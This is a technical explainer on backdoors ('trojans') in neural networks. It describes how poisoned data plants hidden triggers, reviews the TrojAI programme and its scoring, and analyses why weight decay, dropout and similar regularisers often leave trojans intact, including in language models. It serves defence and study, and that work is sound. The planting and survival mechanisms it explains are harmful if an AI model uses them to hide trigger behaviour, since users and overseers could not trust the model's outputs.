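# Why simple regularisation fails to remove neural network trojans, and what works on released models

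## Trojans, released models and how defences are scored

A neural network trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger, which may be a pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or some other property of the input. The attacker also chooses the target, which is the output the network gives when the trigger is present. On all other inputs the network works normally. Many papers call a trojan a backdoor. The word trojan comes from computer security, where it means a malicious program disguised as something harmless. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that a computer with a trojan still works well, so its owner notices nothing. The owner of a network with a trojan notices nothing for the same reason.

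A useful trigger has to be rare in ordinary use. A common trigger would set off the trojan during testing and make users suspicious, according to the software documentation for TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme. The attacker must also be able to show the network the trigger, or at least know when it will appear. Cruder attacks on training data make a network worse at everything, so testing soon exposes them.

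### How a trojan gets into an image classifier

A neural network can be trained to sort photographs of traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels across the training photographs. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

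Now suppose an attacker can reach the training photographs. The attacker copies some of the stop signs, stamps a small yellow square on each copy and labels the copies "speed limit". These copies are the poisoned data, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on defences, found that researchers most often test with rates of 1% and 5%. Nobody has to touch the training procedure. It lowers the average loss as before, and that average now has two parts:

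loss = (1 − ε) × average loss on clean photographs + ε × average loss on stamped photographs

Here ε is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the second part of the loss is negligible early in training. Once the network classifies the clean photographs well, the stamped ones account for most of the remaining loss, and the gradient points towards fitting them too. The network can fit both because no clean photograph has the square. It therefore learns to read traffic signs and also learns that a square on a stop sign means "speed limit". If the attacker stamps signs of every class, the network learns to assign any sign with the square to the target class.

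Relabelled images are the simplest way to plant a trojan. An attacker can also leave every label correct and alter only the images, although such attacks usually need more poisoned examples, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Someone with access to the weights can edit them directly. An attacker can even hide the behaviour in the network's design, but a buyer can compare the design with the published one. Buyers can't check the weights in this way, because nobody can tell what each of a few million numbers is for by looking at them.

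*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first well-known demonstration of a neural network trojan. Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger, then moved to traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The trojaned networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. On clean photographs they averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without a trojan, so a user testing only on clean photographs would have had no reason to reject them. Gu and colleagues also retrained the final layers of a trojaned network to recognise Swedish signs, and the trojan survived in a weaker form. Accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a comparison network without a trojan lost only 2.5 points.

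In 2018, Liu, Ma and colleagues showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that an attacker does not need the original training data. They took trained networks, including one for face recognition, and worked backwards from the weights to construct a trigger and a substitute training set. They then planted the trojan with a short round of retraining. An attacker could download a popular model, alter it this way within hours and republish it under a similar name, and the copy would behave almost exactly like the original.

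### Two defenders

Defences differ mainly in what the defender has access to. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model trainer from a model recipient. The trainer controls the whole training process but uses data collected from outside, some of which may be poisoned. A trainer can search the data for suspicious examples, change the training procedure, or start again. The recipient has the released model's weights, but no training data and no record of how the training went. Any trojan is already in the weights when the recipient gets them.

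The recipient may have some clean data, and the amount matters a great deal. Abad and colleagues treat a small trusted set as a standard assumption in the field, but they object to the many methods that require clean examples from the original training set, which someone who downloads a public model will not have. Requiring new examples of the same kind is more realistic. Ordinary photographs cost little to collect, but medical scans are considerably more expensive.

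Researchers also differ in what they assume the defender knows. Iwahana and colleagues, who work on language models, assume that both of their defenders know the attacker's general purpose, such as making the model comply with harmful requests, but not the trigger. In strictly blind removal, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target, and usually does not know whether the model has a trojan.

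Both defenders can use some of the same tools, but the tools work differently in each case. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Both are forms of regularisation, which means constraints on training that favour simpler or smoother solutions. Engineers use them because a network with fewer quirks tends to do better on new inputs. A trojan looks like the sort of quirk they should discourage, which is why people hope regularisation can be an easy defence.

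The trainer can apply weight decay and dropout from the first step, while the trojan is still forming. The recipient can apply them only during fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further, here usually on a small set of clean data. By then the weights already contain the trojan, so the recipient can learn rather little from an experiment in which weight decay during the original training weakens a trojan. This difference is easy to miss when papers call both uses regularisation. The recipient can also prune the network by deleting units or connections that seem unnecessary or suspicious, then fine-tune it to recover any lost accuracy.

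Most published defences suit someone who receives a model that is already trained. Of the defences Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% operate after training and 33% during it. They consider this a poor balance because a defender who acts earlier has more to work with. But many users never take part in training, so they can only act afterwards.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised effort on the recipient's problem is TrojAI, a programme sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The programme originally aimed to detect trojans "in a completed AI system", in IARPA's words, so that engineers could find a trojaned model before using it. A 2022 extension brought in more kinds of network and added mitigation, which means removing or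 weakening a trojan in a model its owner wants to keep. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, appeared in January 2026.

Reese and colleagues concentrate on finished models for a practical reason. Many organisations buy models from vendors, download them from public repositories or adapt someone else's large general-purpose model, and they see little or none of the training data. Even organisations that have the data could hardly check it, since modern training sets can contain a billion items gathered from the public. A defence that works on the model alone does not require access to the data or a check of its contents. This focus also explains why the programme did only limited work on finding poisoned examples in data sets, and why its results are relevant mainly to those who receive a trained model.

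The programme ran as a series of competitions. Its test team, led by NIST, trained 19,264 networks, about half with trojans. They ranged from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters. In most rounds the team split the models into training, test and holdout sets. Anyone could download the training models, but the others stayed on NIST's machines. Researchers submitted their software as a sealed package, NIST ran it on machines without a network connection, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. This arrangement, which the programme calls sequestered evaluation, kept people from examining the hidden models by hand. The holdout models also helped check whether researchers had tuned their methods to the test set through repeated submissions. Later rounds released fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned.

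The test team also had trouble defining a trojan. A network that keeps mistaking one sign for another may have a trojan or may simply be a poor network. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters slightly after training to make a clean network fail, blur the line further. From the outside, a patch that fools a clean network looks much like a trigger. The test team therefore trained its models to high accuracy and made them as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. False alarms remained a major problem, often because a detector had picked up ordinary errors.

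Removal came late in the programme and received much less testing than detection. The published list of data sets contains two mitigation rounds, both from 2024, one with 311 image classifiers and the other with 23 language models. The hidden test sets held 24 of the classifiers and 21 of the language models. Those 45 models are enough to show that a method works or fails badly, but too few to settle small differences between methods. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved.

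### ASR, clean accuracy and fidelity

Two measurements appear in nearly every experiment on removal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's target output. If the tester stamps the yellow square on 1,000 new photographs of stop signs and the network classifies 950 of them as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 0.95. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly.

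Neither ASR nor clean accuracy is very informative alone. For example, a network that labels every photograph "warning sign" has an ASR of zero but is useless. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy.

TrojAI combined the two in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

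The first factor is the fraction of the ASR that the repair removed, and the second is the fraction of clean accuracy that it kept. Suppose a repair lowers the ASR from 0.95 to 0.10 while accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The first factor is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89, and the second is 0.87 / 0.90, or about 0.97. The fidelity is their product, about 0.86. If another repair reduces the ASR to zero but halves the accuracy, the factors are 1 and 0.5, and the fidelity is 0.50. Language models have no single accuracy figure, so for them the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

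Very different repairs can get the same score. A repair that halves the ASR and leaves accuracy untouched also scores 0.50, but it leaves a working model that the attacker can still control about half the time, whereas the other repair leaves a safe model that nobody would use. A fidelity of 0.86 can also be less reassuring than it sounds. In the example above, one triggered input in ten still succeeds, and an attacker who can show the trigger repeatedly may need only one success.

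Clean models have no trojan to remove, so TrojAI set the first factor to 1 for them. Their fidelity is therefore the fraction of accuracy that survives the repair. The rule makes sense because a recipient who does not know whether a model has a trojan may well repair a clean one, and most defence papers do not discuss what happens then. But a "repair" that changes nothing scores 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one, so it would average 0.50 on an even mixture. The leaderboard also listed accuracy for trojaned and clean models separately, and readers need those figures to interpret the average.

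All these scores depend on the ASR, which only someone who knows the trigger can measure. Testers know the trigger because they planted it. Someone who repairs a downloaded model can measure its clean accuracy, but has to assume that the ASR fell as it did in experiments on other models.

That trust should depend on how closely those experiments resemble the case at hand, and the record is uneven. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared code library and leaderboard, has made comparison easier. It covers 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings. But over 73% of the defences reviewed by Abad and colleagues were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defences themselves, several that did well on small images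 failed on ImageNet-1K, either leaving the ASR high or reducing accuracy to almost nothing. One method kept the ASR at or below 1% there, with accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%, but it filters the data before training starts, so a recipient of a released model could not use it.

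## Why a general penalty leaves a trojan in place

Weight decay removes weights that do little to lower the training loss. During training on poisoned data, a trojan lowers the loss by much more than it adds to the penalty, so the best solution under the penalty includes the trojan. Once the model is released, the poisoned data are gone, and the loss on clean data may not depend on the trojan's weights. If so, only decay changes those weights, and at the usual settings it shrinks them extremely slowly.

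### What a trojan costs during training

With weight decay, training minimises

objective = task loss + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, its square root ‖w‖ is their norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so a step at learning rate η decays the weights by subtracting ηλw from them.

To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose a toy classifier multiplies each pixel of a photograph by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, which is positive for "speed limit" and negative for "stop sign". Stop signs get a logit of −4, which corresponds to 98% confidence. The attacker's yellow square covers 25 pixels, each with the value 1 when the square is present and 0 in every clean photograph. As a vector, the square has a norm of √25 = 5.

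For the classifier to be equally confident in the wrong answer, the square has to move the logit from −4 to +4, a change of 8. The smallest extra weights that achieve this are 8/25 = 0.32 on each of the 25 pixels, with a norm of 8/5 = 1.6. At λ = 0.0005, a common setting for small images, they add

(0.0005 / 2) × 1.6² = 0.00064

to the penalty. Meanwhile the loss on a stamped photograph falls from log(1 + e⁴), about 4.02, to log(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.02. If 1% of the training data are poisoned, the average loss falls by 0.04, roughly 60 times the added penalty.

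The penalty outweighs the trojan's benefit to the training loss only when λ reaches about 0.03. This threshold is λ = εr²/(2a), where ε is the poisoning rate, r is the norm of the trigger and a is the starting distance of the logit from zero, here 4. If an attacker makes the trigger twice as bright, the trainer needs four times the penalty.

This comparison treats the trojan as all or nothing, but training can also produce a weaker one. Allowing for every intermediate strength doesn't change the break-even value of λ. At λ = 0.0005, the objective is lowest when stamped stop signs get a logit of about +4.1, so the full trojan is close to optimal. At the break-even value, the objective is lowest at a logit of exactly 0, which is the boundary between the two labels.

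A penalty of that size also affects legitimate features. Suppose 1% of the photographs show an unusual design of speed-limit sign, which the classifier can tell from a stop sign only by one distinctive patch. If the patch has the same norm as the yellow square, it has the same break-even point, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a feature is legitimate.

The arithmetic is exact for the toy classifier if the other weights stay fixed. In practice, a λ of 0.03 would shrink them too, which would bring the logit for stop signs closer to zero, so the square would need to add less than 8. The 0.03 figure is therefore no guide to setting weight decay in a real network.

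### How far the linear case carries over

Some proofs for linear models don't rely on such convenient numbers. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) show that a single, strong enough poisoned example can plant a trojan in a linear classifier with a squared-norm penalty. How strong it must be depends on how much its direction overlaps with the clean data. With no overlap, its norm must exceed 1/√C, where C is the weight of the training errors relative to the penalty. If the penalty is made four times stronger, the attacker therefore only has to double the norm. They also prove that if the clean data do not vary along the trigger's direction, the poisoned model behaves identically to the clean one on clean data. They don't address whether a trainer would notice such an extreme example.

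A model with more inputs than its task needs has many unused directions. A chapter of *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), based on joint work with Avrim Blum, shows that a random direction in such a model is a suitable trigger with high probability.

A similar balance appears in kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples and which theorists use as a model of very wide networks. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, considers m nearly identical poisoned examples in a training set of n. Their effect on a triggered input is proportional to

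m / (nλ + k × m)

where k is the similarity of a poisoned example to itself. The penalty matters only when nλ is comparable with k × m. With k = 1 and 1% poisoning, a λ of 0.0005 removes about 5% of the effect, and halving it takes a λ of 0.01. The loss here is squared error, so these values aren't on the same scale as the toy's. The formula also assumes that the poisoned examples dominate the prediction near the trigger.

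Stronger weight decay can even help the attacker. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse linear regression on random data. The trojan's success depends on the trigger's average effect on the output divided by the random spread of the outputs, and a stronger penalty reduces both. When the poisoning rate is near the point where the attack starts to work, about 1% in their example, the spread tends to fall faster, so the trojan succeeds more often. The poisoning rate affects how closely the weights line up with the trigger much more than the penalty strength λ does.

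Trojans may be nearly linear even though the deep networks that contain them are not. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training with More Confidence* that stamping a fixed patch on any image sets the same pixels to the same values, so all stamped images lie on one flat surface in the space of possible inputs. A trojaned network assigns that whole surface to the target class. They attribute this to the units that most networks use, whose output is made up of straight-line segments. The argument applies better to fixed patches than to triggers that warp the image or vary from image to image.

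Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1, while gradually raising the influence of the poisoned examples. In the linear classifiers, the norm of the weights grew as they learned the trojan, and the largest new weights were in the corner of the image with the trigger. Strong regularisation could block the trojan, with some loss of clean accuracy. But a more flexible, non-linear classifier learned the trojan with no appreciable growth in its norm, so the trojan increased the penalty little or not at all.

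### Decay without a gradient

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a trojan's weights in place because nothing in that data trains the model either to keep the trojan or to remove it.

Suppose a hidden unit responds only to the yellow square and outputs zero on every clean photograph. On these photographs, the gradient for its outgoing weights is zero because it is a multiple of the unit's output. The gradient for its incoming weights is also zero because, when a unit of the usual kind is off, a small change in its input doesn't change its output. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gives this as the reason fine-tuning on clean data leaves trojan neurons largely unchanged. *BAN* (2024) likewise says that ordinary fine-tuning fails because clean data never activate the trojan.

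With no gradient from the loss, only the decay remains. After t steps a weight that started at w₀ is

w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t × w₀

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.0005, the penalty shrinks a weight by five millionths of its value at each step, so halving it takes about 139,000 steps. A recipient with 2,500 clean photographs in batches of 128 gets 20 steps from each pass through them, and would need about 6,900 passes to halve the weight. A hundred passes, already a long fine-tuning run, would shrink it by 1%.

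*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) gives the general rule that decay has a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the number of steps in a pass converts this to passes, so decay takes more passes on a small clean set, where each pass has fewer steps. On 50,000 photographs, the same half-life would be about 355 passes.

The formula is exact for a silent weight under plain gradient descent, but several details change the result:

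- If incoming and outgoing weights both decay, their product, which determines the trigger's effect, halves in about 69,000 steps.
- Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, multiplies the rate of decay by about ten at its usual setting of 0.9. The half-life of a weight is then about 690 passes.
- The optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, this division cancels out the smallness of λw, and a perfectly silent weight of 0.32 could disappear within a few hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW, a variant that applies decay separately, follows the slow formula.

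The exception for Adam holds only if the gradient from clean data is smaller than λw, which is just 0.00016 in this example.

Real trojans are often not silent in this strict sense. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) examined a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a faint image blended into the whole picture. They fine-tuned the network on 5% of the clean training data and ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how strongly the trigger affected them. The most affected neurons had gradients no smaller than the others. But the network already classified the clean images well, so all the gradients were tiny and the weights hardly moved. After 100 passes over the data, the attack success rate was still 82%.

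A silent pathway is enough for a trojan to survive, but a trojan can also survive without one. With the standard loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to the gap between the network's confidence in the right label and 100%, so clean examples that the network already labels correctly with high confidence barely change its weights. More clean data may not help either. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that fine-tuning on all the available clean samples often left models in what it calls a "backdoor region", where the network still fits the poisoned examples well.

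### Would stronger decay erase only the unused weights?

The recipient could increase the decay, expecting clean data to preserve the useful weights while the unused ones, including the trojan's, shrink towards zero. Halving a silent weight in 100 passes instead of 6,900 would require a λ of about 0.035. This value is close to the earlier break-even by coincidence.

In the toy classifier, the reply is partly right. Suppose each honest feature has the same norm as the yellow square and acts alone, and training runs until the loss and the decay balance. If a feature decides every photograph, its logit falls from 8.7 to 5.0 and the classifier is still more than 99% confident. If it decides only 1% of photographs, its logit falls from 4.7 to 1.4 and confidence falls from 99% to 80%, so modest contrary evidence could now change the answer. A feature absent from all 2,500 photographs decays exactly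 as the trojan does.

This last case is the main weakness of the reply. The original network may have learned from 50,000 photographs or many more, and a small clean set will not exercise everything the network learned. Decay erases whatever the recipient's photographs do not exercise, whether or not an attacker put it there. The recipient would not notice the damage by testing on similar photographs.

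Strong decay may still be reasonable when the clean set is broad and some loss of accuracy is acceptable. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) lists weight decay among four highly effective defences for use after training. But the argument for strong decay depends on useful and harmful weights being separate and on smaller weights having smaller effects, and neither is generally true.

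### When the trojan and the task share neurons

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested whether the trojan and the clean task use separate filters, which are groups of weights that each detect one pattern across the image. They deleted one filter at a time from trojaned image networks and measured how the loss changed on clean and triggered images. Some filters mattered only to the clean task, some only to the trojan and some to neither. Others were hybrids, and deleting them harmed both.

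A neuron shared by the clean task and the trojan can still have a part of its incoming weights that the clean loss does not affect. In an ordinary fully connected layer, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so clean photographs can change those weights only along directions that occur in clean inputs. If the trigger arrives along a direction at right angles to all of them, the part of the weights along that direction gets no gradient, however active the neuron is on clean photographs. That part decays at the slow rate already calculated. The neuron's outgoing weights also serve the clean task, so the clean loss counteracts their decay.

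This is exact as long as the earlier layers don't change. Once they do, the inputs to later layers shift, and the trigger's direction may begin to overlap with clean ones. Fine-tuning on clean data then affects the trojan's weights, but it can strengthen them as easily as weaken them, because it corrects only errors on clean photographs. If the clean task and the trojan depend on the same direction, stronger decay weakens both.

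Overlap between the neurons used by the trojan and those used for the normal task may be hard to avoid when the attacker alters only inputs and leaves the labels correct. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes such an attack on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The trojan relied on neurons that the network also used for its normal task. Pruning the least active neurons did not remove the trojan, even when it continued until clean accuracy had fallen by four points.

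A recipient also cannot rely on the trojan having small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that trojan-related neurons often have larger norms than others. Li and colleagues found the same in most cases, but some more advanced attacks produced filters with smaller norms, which are hard to distinguish from redundant filters.

### Why smaller weights may change nothing

Many networks rescale the signals between layers. Batch normalisation, a common method for images, takes the total arriving at a unit, subtracts its average over the current batch of photographs and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the total averages −3 on clean photographs with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises it to 5. The normalised total is then (5 + 3) / 1 = 8. If decay halves all the unit's incoming weights, the average becomes −1.5, the standard deviation 0.5 and the total with the trigger 2.5.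 The normalised total is still (2.5 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 8.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, proves this in general. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation step by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, so the penalty makes the weights smaller without making the function simpler. The result is exact except for a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. As *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) notes, rescaling has almost no effect with the constant and none without it.

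This undermines even the trainer's small penalty of 0.00064, because a network can reduce the penalty on a trojan by shrinking the whole layer that contains it, without any loss. If the recipient applies the penalty, a silent unit's incoming weights could halve several times without changing how the unit responds to the trigger.

Normalisation cancels the shrinkage only if every weight entering the unit shrinks by the same factor. Layer normalisation, another common method, requires the whole layer to shrink together. If training on the clean task maintains some of a shared neuron's weights while those that respond to the trigger decay, the proportions change and normalisation does not restore them. Batch normalisation also uses fixed averages once a network is in service, and if a recipient freezes those averages during fine-tuning, the shrinkage takes effect. The final layer of a classifier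 usually has no normalisation after it, so decay there does reduce the output.

In a normalised network, weight decay mainly changes the speed of learning. Van Laarhoven shows that, under plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples it. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) concludes that this is the main way decay regularises networks with batch normalisation. A higher learning rate has no effect on a silent unit, because the unit's gradient is zero. Much stronger decay doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) shows that as the weights approach zero, the effective learning rate grows without limit and training breaks down.

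### Dropout and redundancy

Dropout seems better suited to the problem, because it interrupts signals instead of shrinking weights. It switches some units off and scales up the rest to keep the average signal the same. If a single unit supplied the whole push of 8 in the toy example, dropout at a rate of one half would disable the trojan in half of the steps, and the stamped photographs would keep producing a large loss.

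Training can lower that loss by spreading the signal across many units. If 25 units supply 0.32 each, the total push under dropout still averages 8, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and it falls short of the 4 needed to change the label in fewer than 1% of steps. When the model is in use, dropout is off and the full push arrives every time. Weight decay also penalises this arrangement less, since 25 weights of 0.32 have a squared norm of 2.56, against 64 for one weight of 8. Using both penalties together therefore encourages a trojan with many small, redundant parts. These figures are exact when the units are equal and dropout switches them off independently.

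Theoretical work on simple models also suggests that a general penalty can leave a trojan in place. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) finds that when two features nearly always occur together, dropout penalises two large weights on them much less than a single large weight. It also penalises weights on rare features less than weights on common ones. Both findings are relevant to a trojan's trigger, which is rare and whose pixels always appear together.

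*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) simulated a task in which all the useful information was in 50 rare features, each active only 4% of the time, alongside 1,000 irrelevant features that were always active. Dropout did better than weight decay, which has no natural way to penalise some weights more than others. That is an advantage when the rare features are legitimate, but dropout also favours a trigger that reliably predicts its target.

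Dropout's effect is less predictable in deep networks. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), its penalty there can be negative and does not always increase with the dropout rate. The toy calculation shows how a trojan can survive dropout, but not that every trojan in a deep network will spread out in this way.

In a released model with a silent pathway, the trojan's units output zero on clean photographs whether or not dropout switches them off, so fine-tuning with dropout gives them no gradient. Units shared with the clean task do receive a gradient, because dropout makes the network less accurate on clean photographs and so creates errors to correct. These corrections improve accuracy on clean photographs, and they weaken the trojan only where it happens to conflict with the clean task.

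## Regularisation during training on poisoned data

A penalty is most likely to work against a trojan during the original training, while the trojan is still forming. In direct tests, some penalties had no effect, while others cut the ASR by a third or more. The methods that brought the ASR close to zero on most attacks are very different from ordinary regularisation.

Weight decay at its usual strength is the easiest case to judge, because image classifiers are normally trained with it. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 under ten different attacks, with a weight decay of 0.0001. (They are a different team from the Zhu, Wei and colleagues who studied fine-tuning.) With no other defence, the ASR averaged 93%. They didn't repeat the runs without weight decay, so it may have weakened the attacks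 slightly, but it did not stop them.

### Four regularisers and a black square

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared four less common regularisers with no regularisation. They took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further to recognise five kinds of flower. The trigger was a black square 22 pixels wide, in photographs 224 pixels wide. They replaced 10% of the target flower's photographs with photographs of the other four kinds with the trigger added, which poisoned about 2% of the training set. For each regulariser, they trained ten networks for each of the five possible target flowers, 50 in total.

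All four regularisers act on the last layers of the network and do not constrain the size of the weights. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and the final layer uses that list to compute a score for each class.

- Logit squeezing adds the norm of the class scores to the loss, which discourages very confident answers.
- Manifold mixup averages the hidden representations of two images, averages their labels in the same proportion, and trains the network to predict the averaged label.
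- Contrastive loss pulls together the representations of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels, up to a fixed distance.
- Soft nearest neighbour loss penalises the network when an image's closest neighbours, measured by their representations, have a different label.

Without a regulariser, the mean ASR was 82%. Soft nearest neighbour loss reduced it to 51%. Contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced it by less, and manifold mixup didn't help. Clean accuracy barely changed, and it fell most under contrastive loss when the target was a rose. Truong and colleagues conclude that regularisation usually lowers the ASR but can leave it unchanged or raise it slightly.

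A trojan with an ASR of 51% still works. A trojan-free network that classifies 88% of these flowers correctly would give the target label to about 3% of the other flowers by mistake, if its errors fell evenly on the four wrong classes. At an ASR of 51%, an attacker who tries three photographs succeeds at least once 88% of the time, if the attempts are independent. TrojAI's fidelity score for the reduction from 82% to 51% is about 0.38, even with no loss of accuracy. The ASR also varied more from run to run with soft nearest neighbour loss than with the other regularisers, so a single training run could produce a network with an ASR well above the average.

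It isn't clear why soft nearest neighbour loss worked as well as it did. It relies on the training labels, which are false for the poisoned images. If a stamped daisy has the label "tulip", the loss penalises the network for placing it among the daisies, which ought to help the trojan. Contrastive loss and manifold mixup rely on the same false labels.

The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of regulariser. In a separate comparison without regularisers, the black square had an ASR of 75% on ResNet-50 but only 33% on NasNet-Mobile. NasNet-Mobile is more compact and was about five points less accurate on clean flowers. On CIFAR-10 the gap in ASR was only seven points (74% for ResNet-50 and 67% for NasNet-Mobile), so a trainer could not have predicted from the flower results how the networks would do on other images.

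### Backdoor learning curves

Truong and colleagues held the settings of each regulariser fixed. Cinà and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, using simple classifiers and the objective

objective = clean loss + β × poisoned loss + λ × penalty

The parameter β sets how much the poisoned examples count in training, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the clean ones). The backdoor learning curve plots the classifier's loss against β, using the best weights for each value. The loss is measured on test images with the trigger, taking the attacker's target as the right answer. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, the classifier learns the trojan even when the poisoned examples count for very little.

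The steepness at that point is the backdoor learning slope, which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) × arctan(dL/dβ at β = 0)

A classifier that doesn't learn the trojan has a θ of 0. If the loss falls at a rate of one unit per unit of β, θ is 0.5, and θ approaches 1 as the loss falls more steeply.

The mathematics behind the slope also explains how the penalty protects a simple classifier. As β rises from 0, the best weights move at the rate

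dw/dβ = −H⁻¹ × gradient of the poisoned loss

where H is the curvature of the objective, a measure of how strongly it resists a change in the weights. A squared-norm penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. In directions where the clean images vary a lot, the clean loss already supplies most of the curvature, so a moderate increase in λ changes little. But the corner of a handwritten digit is nearly always blank, so the clean loss supplies almost no curvature for the weights on those pixels. If the trigger is in the corner, 2λ is nearly all the resistance it meets, and doubling λ roughly halves the speed at which the classifier starts to learn the trojan. A penalty can therefore slow the trojan much more than the task, at least in a classifier this simple.

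Experiments by Cinà and colleagues support this. They poisoned 10% of the training data for each pair of classes and tried penalty strengths spanning at least six orders of magnitude for the linear classifiers. Stronger penalties flattened the learning curves. In the non-linear classifier, a smoother kernel, which limits how sharply the decision boundary can bend, had the same effect. Some combinations of settings gave both high clean accuracy and a low ASR. They also looked for the training images that most influenced individual predictions. For the flexible classifiers, but not the simple ones, many of these images contained the trigger.

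The range of settings with high accuracy and low ASR shrank each time Cinà and colleagues strengthened the trigger. They doubled the width of the patch, from 3 to 6 pixels on digits and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, and made a faint pattern more visible on larger photographs. In the toy calculation, doubling the width of a patch of fixed brightness quadruples the penalty needed to block it. A trainer who chose a λ that stops the small patch could therefore be unprotected against the large one and see no change in clean accuracy.

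They advise regularising as much as possible and accepting a small loss of accuracy. The slope can help, because it lets a trainer compare settings without retraining on poisoned data for each one. But computing it takes some poisoned images, so the trainer has to guess what the trigger looks like. If the guess is too weak, too many settings will look safe.

The evidence is weaker for deep networks, because Cinà and colleagues varied network size and training time there instead of a penalty. They treated both as measures of complexity, comparing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, and 10 passes over the data with 50. With 5% of the data poisoned, ResNet-50 trained for 50 passes had an ASR of 81% and a clean accuracy of 98.8%, while ResNet-18 trained for 10 passes had 42% and 95.9%. With 15% poisoned, using the smaller network and less training lowered the ASR only from 95% to 88%. The slope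 was also of little use, since θ was above 0.995 for every network at the finest step they tried, whether the ASR was 42% or 95%.

### Adjusting the penalty to the attack

A trainer could also choose λ after seeing the poisoned data, by trying several values and keeping the best. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and Spencer (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied this for classifiers with two penalties, one on the squares of the weights (L2) and one on their absolute values (L1). In their model, the attacker designs the poisoned data knowing that the trainer will choose λ again in response. They found that earlier analyses, which kept λ fixed, overstated how vulnerable classifiers are and were too pessimistic about regularisation, and that fixing λ in advance can harm performance.

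This result concerns cruder attacks that make a classifier worse at everything. A stronger penalty that repairs this damage improves accuracy on trusted examples, so a search based on that accuracy can find it. Blocking a trojan doesn't improve accuracy on those examples, and if the penalty needed to block it lowers accuracy by a point, the search will reject it. Retuning helps against trojans only if the trainer also tests with a trigger close to the attacker's.

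### Clipped and noisy gradients

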